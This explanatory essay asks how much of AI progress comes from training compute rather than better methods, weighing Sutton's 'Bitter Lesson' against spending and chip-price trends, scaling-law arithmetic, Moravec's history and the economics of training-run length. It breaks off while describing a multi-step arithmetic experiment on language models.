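# How much of AI progress comes from more computing power, and why its gains look small in one year and large over several

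## What is claimed about compute and the timing of AI progress

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) comes partly from better methods and partly from more computing power, or "compute", meaning the amount of arithmetic a system performs. Researchers have long disagreed about how much of the progress comes from compute. The larger its share, the more the pace of AI depends on chips, electricity and money rather than on who has the good ideas.

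The best-known case for compute is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Rich Sutton, a computer scientist who helped found the field of reinforcement learning. Sutton looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit computation are the most effective in the end, "by a large margin". He added that researchers keep missing this because the advantage hardly shows while a project is under way.

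### Sutton's argument

The argument starts from the cost of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. (The roboticist Hans Moravec had argued from the same trend long before.) Researchers on a single project barely notice the fall because they finish with roughly the machines they started with, so they treat computation as constant. If computation is constant, one of the few ways left to improve a program is to build in what people know about the problem, such as how good players judge a position or how the vocal tract shapes a vowel.

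Sutton grants that building knowledge into a program "always helps in the short term" and that researchers find it satisfying. But Sutton argues that it takes time away from methods that could use more computation, and that it tends to complicate programs in ways that make extra computation harder to use. Meanwhile, computation keeps getting cheaper, and massively more of it becomes available over "a slightly longer time than a typical research project". By then the knowledge-based program has reached a plateau, and programs built on search (examining a great many possible moves or solutions) and learning (adjusting a program automatically, from data or practice) overtake it. Sutton singles out search and learning because they seem to keep improving however much computation they get, and cites chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision as fields where they overtook knowledge-based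 programs.

Sutton's argument is vague about timing. "Slightly longer" than a project suggests a few years, but the reversals he describes were much further apart; he puts Go twenty years behind chess. The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen raised this problem in his notes on the essay: "ultimately" might mean 5 years, or 20, or 100, and someone choosing an approach for the next five to ten years needs to know which.

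### Two claims, and the length of a research cycle

Sutton's essay combines two claims. The **share claim** is that growth in compute explains most AI progress over a given period. The **timing claim** is that gains from scaling (giving the same kind of method more compute) look small within one research cycle and become large over several years. Either could be true without the other. Compute might explain most of the progress in every year, so its advantage would be visible without waiting. Or its gains might build up slowly, as Sutton describes, and still account for less than half of total progress.

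A research cycle here is the time from starting a project or a model generation to getting its result. Its length varies a good deal, and for a conference paper it is perhaps a year. NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, took full papers until 6 May 2026 and set 24 September for its decisions, so review alone took four and a half months. A doctorate includes several such cycles. The US statistics agency NCSES reports in *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients* that the median for 2024 was 5.6 years from entering the doctoral program. Doctoral students may fit Sutton's description best, because they can choose an approach that suits the computers available in their first year and still be using it when they defend their thesis in the sixth.

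Companies that build large models face limits that are partly economic. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field, calculates that training runs of more than about nine months are a poor use of resources. Chips and methods improve during the run, so a developer would do better to start later with the better ones. This is Sutton's reasoning applied to a single run. Epoch AI also notes that weeks or months often pass between the end of training and the announcement. Updates now come faster than that. In Epoch AI's records, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro are twelve weeks apart. Full generations take longer. GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5 came out roughly two and a half years apart, and Epoch AI found dramatic improvements at each step on the prominent tests of the day.

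So a research cycle can mean anything from a few months to about three years. The timing claim is much easier to defend for short cycles than for long ones, because a company's stock of chips cannot change much in twelve weeks. Over a full model generation the stock can change enormously, and the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was clearly large.

### The terms

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) uses the standard approximation for language models, which is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Meta's largest Llama 2 model, from 2023, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 2 trillion tokens, which gives about 8 ×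 10^23 operations.

Most of that goes on *pretraining*, where a model learns to predict the next token in a vast body of text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), regards pretraining as the source of a model's intelligence and most other techniques as ways of harnessing it. *Pretraining loss* is the average error of the model's predictions on unseen text, so lower is better. If a model gives every correct next token a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4 and its loss is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39.

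*Reinforcement learning* comes afterwards. The model attempts problems or whole tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. In late 2024, developers began using much more reinforcement learning, and more computation for each answer, to make "reasoning" models that work through intermediate steps before replying. Epoch AI reports in *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* that progress on most of its measures of ability sped up at about the same time.

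*Algorithmic progress* means reaching the same ability with less training compute, through better methods or better data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes *effective compute* as training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained. If a developer uses the same amount of training compute as last year, but its methods now need half as much for any given result, its effective compute has doubled.

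In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) breaks down the fall in the cost of training a model to GPT-2's level. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019. Seven years later, nanochat, a small open system by the programmer Andrej Karpathy, reached the same score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, roughly 600 times less. Byrnes roughly guesses that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better learning methods 5, engineering fitted to the particular chips 2.5, and better training text 8. Only the learning methods and the text reduce the number of operations required. On these guesses, algorithmic progress in the strict sense was about 40-fold (5 × 8), and anyone who now performs as many operations as GPT-2 took has 40 times its effective compute. The factor of 6 is *price-performance*, or how much computation a dollar buys, and is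 the only one of the four that Sutton's essay relies on.

### Where the two claims pull apart

On Sutton's account, compute should explain rather little of short-run progress, because gains within a project come from human knowledge. Mertens and colleagues found something close to the opposite. They studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, excluding reasoning models, and attributed 80 to 90% of the performance of *frontier models*, the most capable at a given date, to training compute. Between the first and last parts of that period, the training compute of the top-scoring model in their data rose by a factor of nearly 5,000 (3.7 powers of ten), while methods that spread across the whole industry made training 7.5 times more efficient (0.9 powers of ten). They estimate that scaling alone could account for the entire rise in the top score, which took place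 within two and a half years, about the length of one GPT generation.

Some of this conflict comes from describing different situations. Sutton's researcher has a fixed set of machines, so every improvement has to come from something other than more compute. Mertens and colleagues studied an industry that was buying machines as fast as it could. A researcher inside one of those companies could be right that a year's gains all came from clever ideas, and an outsider comparing the company's successive models could also be right that most of the gains between them came from compute.

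But some of it remains. Sutton treats added computation as something that arrives from outside, shortly after a project ends. A company that can multiply its own budget for the next model does not have to wait. If frontier compute can grow a thousandfold in two years, that supports the claim about compute's share of AI progress but weakens the claim about when its gains appear.

The conflict also comes partly from confusing two contrasts. Sutton contrasts human knowledge of a subject with general methods, while Mertens and colleagues contrast compute with everything else. The Transformer, the network design introduced in 2017 and used in nearly all current language models, shows the difference. It has no built-in grammar and makes good use of more computation, so it is the kind of method Sutton recommends, but it counts as algorithmic progress in any accounting that separates compute from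 methods. A low share for compute would therefore not support writing rules by hand. Training data is harder to classify. Companies pay human experts to write examples for their models, as Byrnes points out, and this looks a good deal like a return to human knowledge.

### Three things "explains" can mean

The share of AI progress that compute is said to "explain" also depends on which of at least three meanings of the word people use.

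It may mean that compute **accounts for differences** between models. This is a statistical claim, and the share depends heavily on which differences are measured. The 80 to 90% figure applies to the scores of the very best models. When Mertens and colleagues analyzed the differences among all 809 models, training compute accounted for only 32%. Much of the rest came from each developer's own techniques and from peculiarities of single models, which matter more among the hundreds of small models than among the best ones. Neither figure is wrong, but quoting either as "the share of AI progress due to compute" omits which models were compared.

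The claim may also mean that **progress would have stopped** without more compute. The share of past variation attributed to compute can't settle this, because developers without new chips would have put their effort elsewhere. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Vladimir Ivanov, November 2026) addresses the question indirectly, by measuring how fast reasoning models with downloadable weights improved when the pretraining loss of the underlying model stayed the same. Their ability, on an index that Epoch AI computes from many tests, still rose 52% as fast as it did at the frontier of such models, with an uncertainty range of 35 to 75%. So improvement did not depend wholly on better pretraining. Compute could still vary, though, because reinforcement learning and longer reasoning both use it, and either may have supplied part of that 52%.

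The remaining meaning is that **compute increases the advantage of new methods**. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measures this advantage as a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old method would need to match the new one. For the Transformer over the LSTM, the older design it displaced, the gain was 7.9-fold at an easy target and 29-fold at a harder one that took more compute to reach. Byrnes explains how this affects estimates of algorithmic progress. Suppose the whole field switches to Transformers in 2018 and then invents nothing for seven years, but keeps building larger ones. If the Transformer's advantage is ten times greater at the 2025 scale, the usual method of estimation will show a tenfold gain from algorithms over those years, even though the algorithms did not change. The gain required both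 the new design and the extra compute, so there is no clear way to assign a share to each.

### What would count for and against the timing claim

Sutton's timing claim is almost impossible to disprove as he wrote it, because whenever general methods do worse, the setback may be only temporary. The claim can be tested if a research cycle means at most three years and the longer period means five years or more.

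Within a cycle, good new methods should bring larger gains than the compute added in the same time. Some recent results seem to fit this pattern. In September 2026, Magic reported in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* that it had matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open-weight model from China, with about 50 times fewer operations. A company with few chips could hardly have achieved a gain of that size by buying more compute. However, Magic developed its recipe over "a while", so the gain may come from several cycles.

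A large gain from scaling within a single year would count against the claim, and one may have occurred recently. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate from OpenAI's figures that its pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. If a surge in compute caused this acceleration, the timing claim fails for the year that offered the best test of it, but the claim survives if better methods were the cause. A fall in loss alone is not enough to determine which was responsible.

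Over the longer span, a general method that loses at first should win later *because of* the added compute. Nielsen guesses that in 1997 the approach behind AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess from the rules alone, would have lost badly to IBM's Deep Blue, which combined enormous search with thousands of features that drew on expert knowledge. That would fit the prediction, but Nielsen admits to having no evidence for it. Evidence would come from running the old method on new machines and the new method on old ones. Without that comparison, the effect of two decades of better chips can't be separated from the effect of better ideas.

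Specialized systems that stay ahead for years would be evidence on the other side. Drew Breunig (2025), in *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?*, proposes the chess program Stockfish, which has led since 2020 and uses a small neural network inside a search built for chess. The network is hundreds of times smaller than the largest one used by Leela, a rival that learned by playing at huge scale. This counterexample is only partly convincing, because Stockfish took its learning techniques from Leela and uses its computation for search, one of the two methods Sutton favors. Nielsen gives a clearer example in factoring large whole numbers, where algorithms based on human understanding have brought far more progress than Moore's law has. One could object that factoring is not AI, but Nielsen answers that this wins the argument by definition if "AI" means only problems on which hand-designed methods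 do badly.

That objection also applies to Sutton's examples. All four come from fields where general methods had already proved better, and Breunig observes that they all have clear goals and plentiful data. A fair test would use fields chosen in advance, including some, such as running an office, where nobody can say exactly what a good result is.

The timing claim applies only if more compute becomes available, so a halt in compute growth would not refute it. Nielsen expected the claim to weaken gradually as Moore's law slowed.

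## Where the extra computing power comes from

The compute in a training run equals the money spent on it multiplied by price-performance, the amount of compute a dollar buys. Compute can grow because price-performance improves, as Sutton assumed, or because developers spend more. Since 2020, most of the growth has come from higher spending.

### Cheaper chips and larger budgets

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with an uncertainty range of fourfold to sixfold, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026). The cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year. Performance per dollar of AI chips has risen 1.49-fold a year since 2023, doubling about every 1.7 years. Multiplying the growth rates for cost and performance per dollar gives 5.2-fold a year, close to the growth in compute.

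Growth factors multiply, so we can compare their logarithms to find how much each contributes. The natural logarithm of 1.49 is 0.40 and that of 5 is 1.61, so cheaper chips supply about 25% of the growth. The same calculation for spending gives 78%. The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because the rates cover different periods. The starting date matters somewhat. With the 1.35-fold yearly improvement in price-performance that Epoch AI used in another calculation, the share from cheaper chips drops to 19%.

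Estimates that cover a single period are similar. Epoch AI estimates that spending on AI chips rose 16-fold from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, from $3.8 billion to $60 billion a quarter, while performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold. Cheaper chips therefore again account for a quarter of the growth in computing power. For leading AI supercomputers, Epoch AI found that performance doubled every 9 months and purchase cost doubled every 13 months, so better price-performance accounts for about 30% of the growth. But the share can change quickly. If the count of chip sales starts in early 2024, after the first rush that followed ChatGPT, cheaper chips account for nearly half of the growth. That figure covers the whole industry, though, and the largest training runs grew faster.

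Chips' performance per dollar also improved in bursts. It rose by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over the market. Someone who started an 18-month project in early 2023 would have been right to treat the price of computation as fixed, as Sutton describes.

The 1.49-fold figure has a range of 1.36 to 1.66 and relies on manufacturers' peak speeds. Real programs often gain less, partly because memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) found that the speed of Nvidia's data-center chips doubled every 1.4 to 1.7 years in the two number formats most relevant to AI, while their memory size and bandwidth doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years. The chips' release prices doubled about every five years, so performance per dollar doubled every 2 to 2.5 years. But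 Epoch AI's measure counts an 8-bit operation as half of a 16-bit one, so developers who switch to shorter numbers get more operations per dollar than the measure shows.

### More chips and longer runs

A larger budget can pay for more chips or for more time on them. Epoch AI estimated how much these and faster chips each contributed to the growth in compute for leading models since 2018. The speed of each chip grew 1.41-fold a year, the number of chips 1.69-fold and the length of the run 1.53-fold. On a log scale, faster chips supplied 27% of the growth, more chips 41% and longer runs 33%. The three factors multiply to 3.6, somewhat less than the 4.2-fold growth in compute that Epoch AI measured, because some of the numbers are missing for many models. Higher spending also explains part of the 27%, since developers paid more for each of the faster chips.

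Companies now use many more chips to train an AI system. Google used 800 graphics chips for one system in 2016, while Meta used 16,384 for its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024 (Rahman, *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016*). The later chips were also much faster.

AI companies paid for this by raising their compute budgets. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Its spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to about $50 billion for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Much of this money goes to answering users' requests. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* explains that even within research and development, most of the spending goes to experiments, synthetic data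 and models that the company never releases, rather than to the run that produces the released model. The fivefold growth therefore covers only part of these companies' computing, and the total could grow at a different rate.

The world's supply of AI chips is growing more slowly than the computing power used in the largest training runs. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Longer runs make up part of the difference. Epoch AI estimates that training runs for frontier language models have grown 1.4-fold longer each year since 2020. At that rate, for the total compute of a run to grow fivefold a year, the computing power in use at any one moment must grow about 3.6-fold. The computing power of the largest single data center has grown almost that fast, doubling every seven months since August 2024 (about 3.3-fold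 a year), according to Epoch AI.

But when the computing power used for a training run grows 3.6-fold a year and the supply grows only 2.5-fold, the run takes a larger fraction of the world's chips each year. This can't continue indefinitely, though there has been room for it because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30% of global AI compute in 2025.

### What falling prices would have done alone

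If current rates continued, the multiples of today's compute would be as follows.

| Source of growth | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cheaper chips alone (1.49-fold a year) | 1.5 | 3.3 | 7.3 |
| Larger budgets alone (3.5-fold a year) | 3.5 | 43 | 525 |
| Full trend in training compute (5-fold a year) | 5 | 125 | 3,125 |

Cheaper chips alone would take four years to increase compute as much as the full trend does in one. A research group with a fixed budget would wait almost six years for ten times as much compute. The uncertainty in the rates hardly affects the comparison. After five years, cheaper chips alone would give between 5 and 13 times as much compute, and the full trend would give between about 1,000 and 7,800 times as much.

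On a fixed budget, recent price trends fall well short of the massive increase in computation that Sutton expected soon after a typical project ends. A sevenfold gain in five years is useful, but far too small to explain the growth in frontier training. Sutton's advice could still be right, because a method that uses computation well benefits whether the computation got cheaper or somebody paid for more. But his explanation needs changing, since compute has become plentiful over the last several years mainly because companies decided to buy it.

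Companies presumably raised their budgets because earlier models had worked well, so some of the growth in compute is a result of AI progress as well as a cause. This makes the claim about compute's share of that progress harder to interpret. A leading company's largest training run may now grow fivefold in a year. If the gains over that year still look small, the reason must be how extra compute affects a model's loss.

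### The trend before large language models

The importance of spending was already visible in 2018, when OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, widely known as "AI and Compute", estimated the compute behind well-known results since 2012. AlexNet, the image classifier that started the boom in neural networks, trained for five or six days on two graphics chips. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, took 300,000 times as much compute. Compute had grown about tenfold a year, doubling every 3.4 months. At one doubling every two years, it would have grown less than tenfold over the whole period.

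OpenAI attributed the growth partly to better hardware, but mainly to researchers who kept finding ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. Until 2014 most results used between one and eight chips, and over the next two years large ones used 10 to 100. Beyond that, dividing the training examples among more chips brought diminishing returns. Researchers then learned to use more chips by training with huge batches of examples and by running many variants of a network at once to find the best design. Part of the growth in compute therefore depended on algorithmic progress, so crediting all AI progress to compute would overlook that contribution.

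Carey's *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018) called this growth "astoundingly fast" and asked how long it could last. The growth appears to have slowed soon, although OpenAI's choice of famous results may also have exaggerated it. Over the longer period since 2010, Epoch AI finds growth of 4.4-fold a year, mostly from increased spending.

OpenAI later added results going back to 1959. From then until 2012, compute doubled about every two years, roughly in line with Moore's law. Sutton's explanation fits this period best, since researchers got more computation at about the rate it became cheaper. Moravec, who worked in AI for much of that time, remembered it differently.

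### Moravec's argument from raw power

In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), Moravec argued that a shortage of computing power was distorting AI research. He estimated from the structure of the eye and visual cortex that a person applies 10,000 simple operations, such as detecting edges, to a million-pixel image every second. A PDP-10, the standard machine in AI laboratories at the time, needed 160 seconds for one such operation, which made it 1.6 million times too slow to match human vision. A separate estimate for the whole brain, based on the number of neurons and how fast they can switch, also gave a factor of about a million.

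Moravec thought the gap could close in a decade. The price of an electronic function had fallen tenfold every five years, and he expected a hundredfold fall in the next five because microprocessors were entering the mass market. A million dollars could already buy a thousand small computers, each somewhat less powerful than a PDP-10. After a further thousandfold fall in price, the same sum would buy the equivalent of a million. Meanwhile, he wrote, researchers were using up their effort looking for solutions that needed little computing power and might not exist. He compared the problem to flight, which is very hard with a weak engine and much easier with a strong one.

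John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, replied in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) that existing ideas might fail to produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the power. He also thought that existing computers might be enough if somebody programmed them well. His best objection used Moravec's own estimates, by which a PDP-10 could fully process an image in 160,000 seconds, or just under two days. If vision lacked only computing power, Moravec could demonstrate a solution by letting a program run that long.

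This is a good test for telling a shortage of computing power from a shortage of ideas. It is less decisive for research, because nobody finds the right program on the first attempt. Moravec had argued that faster machines would let researchers compare competing schemes by experiment, which would be hopeless at two days per image. McCarthy granted that the shortest path to AI might include the million-fold increase in computing power.

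Two decades later, the predicted breakthrough had not come. Moravec's explanation was that as computing became cheaper, AI researchers bought cheaper computers instead of more powerful ones. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) reports that computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, while the power available to an AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second). *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998) describes researchers moving from $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s to $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations by the end of that decade. More researchers had computers, but funding for each machine fell about as fast as the price of computation, so each researcher could run hardly more than before.

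After 1990, computers could not get much cheaper, so improvements finally went into making them more powerful. Their power roughly doubled each year, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 MIPS by 1998. Moravec credited this growth for the sudden progress in reading text, recognizing speech and driving robots cross-country. Chess programs had escaped the earlier stagnation in computing power because computer companies lent their best machines to run them.

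Moravec's account and OpenAI's two-year doubling before 2012 could both be correct, despite seeming to conflict, because they describe different things. OpenAI counted the total operations used to train prominent systems, which may have had unusually large computers or long runs. Moravec described the speed of the machines that ordinary researchers had. OpenAI's older estimates are also rough and were meant only to be within a factor of ten. If both accounts are correct, Sutton's explanation applies to a few projects but not to most of the field.

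The economist Robin Hanson raised this difficulty in an exchange with Moravec (1998), asking whether progress depended on the median researcher's computer or on the largest one available to anybody. He pointed out that if it depended on the median, the field could speed up by giving supercomputers to a few people and firing everyone else. AI companies have since done something similar by concentrating enormous computing power in a few laboratories, though university researchers did not have to leave the field.

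Between 1960 and 1990, computation got cheaper, but budgets shrank enough to cancel the gain, so a researcher could have ended the period with a machine no more powerful than at the start. From 2012 on, budgets grew while prices fell, and both changes increased the computing power researchers could buy.

### When it pays to wait

Falling prices also create a scheduling problem. If next year's computer will be faster, a long calculation may finish sooner if it starts later. Five astronomers at the University of Arizona worked this out in a half-joking paper that, by their own account, took two days to write. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues (1999), in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, assumed a fixed budget that buys twice as much speed every 18 months. If a job would take N months on today's machine, and its owner waits s months before buying a new one, it finishes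 after

s + N × 2^(−s/18) months.

The total time is the wait plus the shortened calculation. Suppose a job would take 41.2 months on a computer bought today. After a 12-month wait, the same money buys a computer 1.59 times as fast, which does the job in 26 months. The total is 38 months, so the owner finishes about three months sooner and has the first year free for other things.

Waiting another month delays the start by a month, so it helps only if the faster machine shortens the job by more than a month. At this rate of progress, speed improves by about 3.85% a month, and 3.85% of 26 months is one month. A job that would take less than 26 months should therefore start at once, and the owner of a longer one should wait until it would take 26 months.

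Because price-performance grows 1.49-fold a year, the break-even point is now about 30 months. Most research projects are shorter than that or consist of many shorter calculations, so the researchers in Sutton's essay who ignore the falling price of computation are scheduling their work sensibly. They may still be making a separate mistake by choosing a method that others will overtake as computation gets cheaper.

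Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) applied the same reasoning to AI in *The longest training run*. They imagined a developer with a fixed budget and a deadline who wants as much computation as possible by that date. The best length for the run is 1/g, where g is the continuous yearly rate of improvement (the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor). Based on the price-performance trend at the time, g was 0.281, which gives about 3.6 years, far longer than any developer trains a model.

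Better methods explain much of the difference, because a developer usually fixes the training recipe at the start. Epoch AI's more recent estimates are that price-performance grows 1.35-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, which makes g 0.30 + 1.10 = 1.40. The best length for a training run is then 1/1.40 of a year, or 8.6 months, which is the source of the nine-month limit. Almost four fifths of g comes from algorithms, so by this calculation the main reason not to train for years is that somebody will soon find a better way to train. However, the estimate of algorithmic progress is very uncertain, and the range for the longest sensible run is 6 to 14 months.

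Sevilla and colleagues found that growing budgets are another reason to wait, but only if the developer can't add chips to a run already under way. A developer who can add them can start now and spend new money as it comes in. If a developer rents chips and the run needs only a small part of those available, the best plan is to wait until just before the deadline and then use a very large number of them briefly. All these calculations leave out what a developer learns from finishing a run, which is a good reason to start sooner.

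Training runs have been getting longer. On current trends, Epoch AI expects frontier runs to reach the limit on their length around May 2027, though this could happen as late as 2029 or could already have happened. After that, developers will have to add chips faster to keep training compute growing at the same rate.

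## Why one year of scaling shows little and five years show much

Researchers estimate how much a fivefold increase in compute improves a model by using a *scaling law*, a formula that gives loss as a function of compute, model size or data. They find one by training models from small to large and fitting a curve to their losses.

### The formula and its exponent

For compute, the usual formula is

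L = E + A × C^(−a).

L is the pretraining loss and C is the training compute. E is the irreducible loss, the error that would remain even with unlimited compute because text is partly unpredictable. The other term, A × C^(−a), is the *reducible loss*, the part a better model could remove. The constant A sets the size of the reducible loss at a given amount of compute, and better methods can lower it. The *scaling exponent*, a, sets how fast the reducible loss falls as compute grows.

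Multiplying compute by k shrinks the reducible loss to k^(−a) times its former size. For a given k, the percentage fall depends only on the exponent a, not on A or E.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) got an exponent of 0.050 for compute, using a formula with no irreducible loss. Gundlach and colleagues report that later researchers thought the 2020 exponents were off because the models were small, the parameter counts left out the parameters that represent individual tokens, and every run had the same warm-up (the opening phase of training) whatever its size. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) counted all the parameters. They got an exponent of 0.154 and found that a developer with more compute should enlarge the model and the training text in equal proportion.

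*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian et al., 2024) reports values from 0.092 to 0.106, and Gundlach and colleagues got 0.093 when they split text into tokens the same way. Hoffmann's team used different text and split it differently, and both choices affect the loss, so the gap between 0.09 and 0.15 may have little to do with the models. Extrapolation is a bigger worry, because the largest Transformer in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments had 29 million parameters, over 2,000 times fewer than the largest Llama 2.

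### One year and five years

Suppose the exponent is 0.1. A year of fivefold growth in compute leaves 5^(−0.1) = 0.85 of the reducible loss, a fall of 15%. Five such years multiply compute by 3,125 and leave 0.45 of it, a fall of 55%. A group with a fixed budget, which gains only from chips getting cheaper at 1.49-fold a year, sees a fall of 4% in one year and 18% in five. Other exponents change the sizes but not the pattern:

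| Scaling exponent | 1 year at 5-fold | 5 years at 5-fold | 1 year at 1.49-fold | 5 years at 1.49-fold |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.050 (Kaplan) | 8% | 33% | 2% | 9% |
| 0.093 (Gundlach) | 14% | 53% | 4% | 17% |
| 0.1 (example) | 15% | 55% | 4% | 18% |
| 0.154 (Hoffmann) | 22% | 71% | 6% | 26% |

The gains look even smaller on a chart of total loss. Gundlach and colleagues put the irreducible loss at 1.9 in their experiments, so a model with a loss of 2.9 would have 1.0 left to remove. One year's 15% cut in that 1.0 would lower the total to 2.75, a drop of only 5%. After five years the total would be 2.35, or 19% lower than at the start.

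The GPT series gives some idea of what these percentages mean to a user. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, estimates that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took about 70 times as much compute as the model before. With an exponent of 0.1, a 70-fold increase cuts reducible loss by 35%. Compute growing fivefold a year takes 2.6 years to increase that much, which is about the time between the releases of GPT-3 and GPT-4. So a widely noticed improvement corresponds to a cut of about a third, and one year of scaling provides a bit less than half of that.

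### A race between two methods

The formula can also estimate how long the contest that Sutton described would take. Suppose one team builds in expert knowledge that cuts reducible loss by 30% at once, but its method can't use extra compute. A rival team only adds compute. The rival catches up when k^(−0.1) = 0.7, which takes 35 times the starting compute. If its compute grows fivefold a year, that takes about 2.2 years. If its compute grows only because chips get cheaper, it takes about 9 years.

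For a head start h (here 0.3) and a yearly growth factor g, the catch-up time in years is

t = ln(1/(1 − h)) / (a × ln g).

The two waits depend as much on the exponent as on the growth rate. With Hoffmann's exponent of 0.154 they shorten to 1.4 and 5.8 years, and with Kaplan's 0.050 they lengthen to 4.4 and 18 years. They also depend on how large a head start the trick gives. At an exponent of 0.1 and fivefold annual growth, a 10% head start lasts eight months and a 50% head start lasts more than four years.

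Sutton expected the extra computation to arrive in "slightly longer" than a typical project. A wait of 2.2 years fits that description, but it requires the budget to grow 3.5-fold each year. Cheaper computation, the mechanism he named, gives a wait of nine years on its own, longer than a doctorate. A student on a fixed budget who chose the hand-tuned method would graduate well before the method that relies on more computation caught up. At a company whose compute grows fivefold a year, that method would pull ahead within a single GPT generation, while the people who chose the hand-tuned one still worked there.

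All of this assumes that the tuned method gains nothing from more compute. If both methods improve with the same exponent, the tuned one stays 30% ahead, which is always equivalent to having 35 times as much compute. Many improvements to language models seem to last in this way. When Gundlach and colleagues removed four design changes made since 2017 from a modern Transformer, its exponent hardly changed. The rival method can also adopt such improvements. Sutton's conclusion therefore holds only for techniques that get in the way of using more compute, as he claimed built-in human knowledge does.

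The model also assumes that the tuners stop after one success. If they instead find a further 10% cut every year, the rival still overtakes them at fivefold annual growth in computing power, but after 6.4 years rather than 2.2. With cheaper chips alone it never catches up, because its 4% annual cut is smaller than the tuners' 10%. For most of the history of AI, then, a steady supply of modest ideas could have kept hand-tuned programs ahead indefinitely. If Sutton is right that they reached a plateau, the plateau mattered as much to the outcome as the falling price of computation.

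The formula may also become less reliable over five years of fivefold growth. If the model and the text grow in equal proportion, 3,125 times the compute requires about 56 times as much text, and that much good new text may not exist. The prediction also depends on the exponent staying the same over the whole range. The value of A can change at any time as developers improve their methods and data, which may be one reason OpenAI's loss has recently fallen so much faster than its earlier trend.

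### Do the gains compound?

Compute compounds, since each year's growth multiplies the total from earlier years. The reduction in loss gets smaller each year, though people often say that the gains from scaling compound. If the reducible loss starts at 100 and the scaling exponent is 0.1, multiplying compute by five each year lowers the loss to 85, 72, 62, 53 and 45 over five years. The first year removes 15 points and the fifth removes 8, although the fifth year adds 625 times as much compute as the first.

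The 55% fall in loss over five years is less than five times the 15% fall over one year. By this measure, scaling shows more over five years only because the period is longer. Any compounding must come from how loss translates into ability, since a small reduction in loss might bring a large increase in ability.

### Small gains in accuracy and longer tasks

A small gain in accuracy can make a large difference on tasks with many steps. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the task, it completes n steps with probability p^n. At 99% per step, it finishes about half of all 69-step tasks. At 99.5%, it finishes about half of all 138-step tasks. The extra half a percentage point would barely change its score on a test of single questions, but it doubles the length of task the model can finish half the time.

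*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) gives a general formula in which the longest task a model completes with success rate s has about ln(s)/ln(p) steps, where p is its accuracy on each step. For s = 0.5 and high accuracy, this is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error doubles the length. Successive doublings take accuracy from 99% to 99.5%, then to 99.75%, then to 99.875%. On a chart of accuracy, progress seems to be running out, even though task length doubles each time.

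The yearly sums above can feed into this formula, given one further assumption, which is that a model's mistakes per step fall in proportion to its reducible loss. Starting from 99% accuracy, with an exponent of 0.1 and fivefold growth in compute, the results would be:

| Years | Compute | Reducible loss | Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 99.00% | 69 |
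| 1 | 5 | 85 | 99.15% | 81 |
| 3 | 125 | 62 | 99.38% | 112 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 45 | 99.55% | 155 |

Task length compounds slowly here, at about 17% a year, so it takes more than four years to double.

### What happened when models had to keep going

Sinha and colleagues tested the idea with a task whose steps were so simple that only their number could make it hard. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The model did not need outside knowledge or have to make its own plan.

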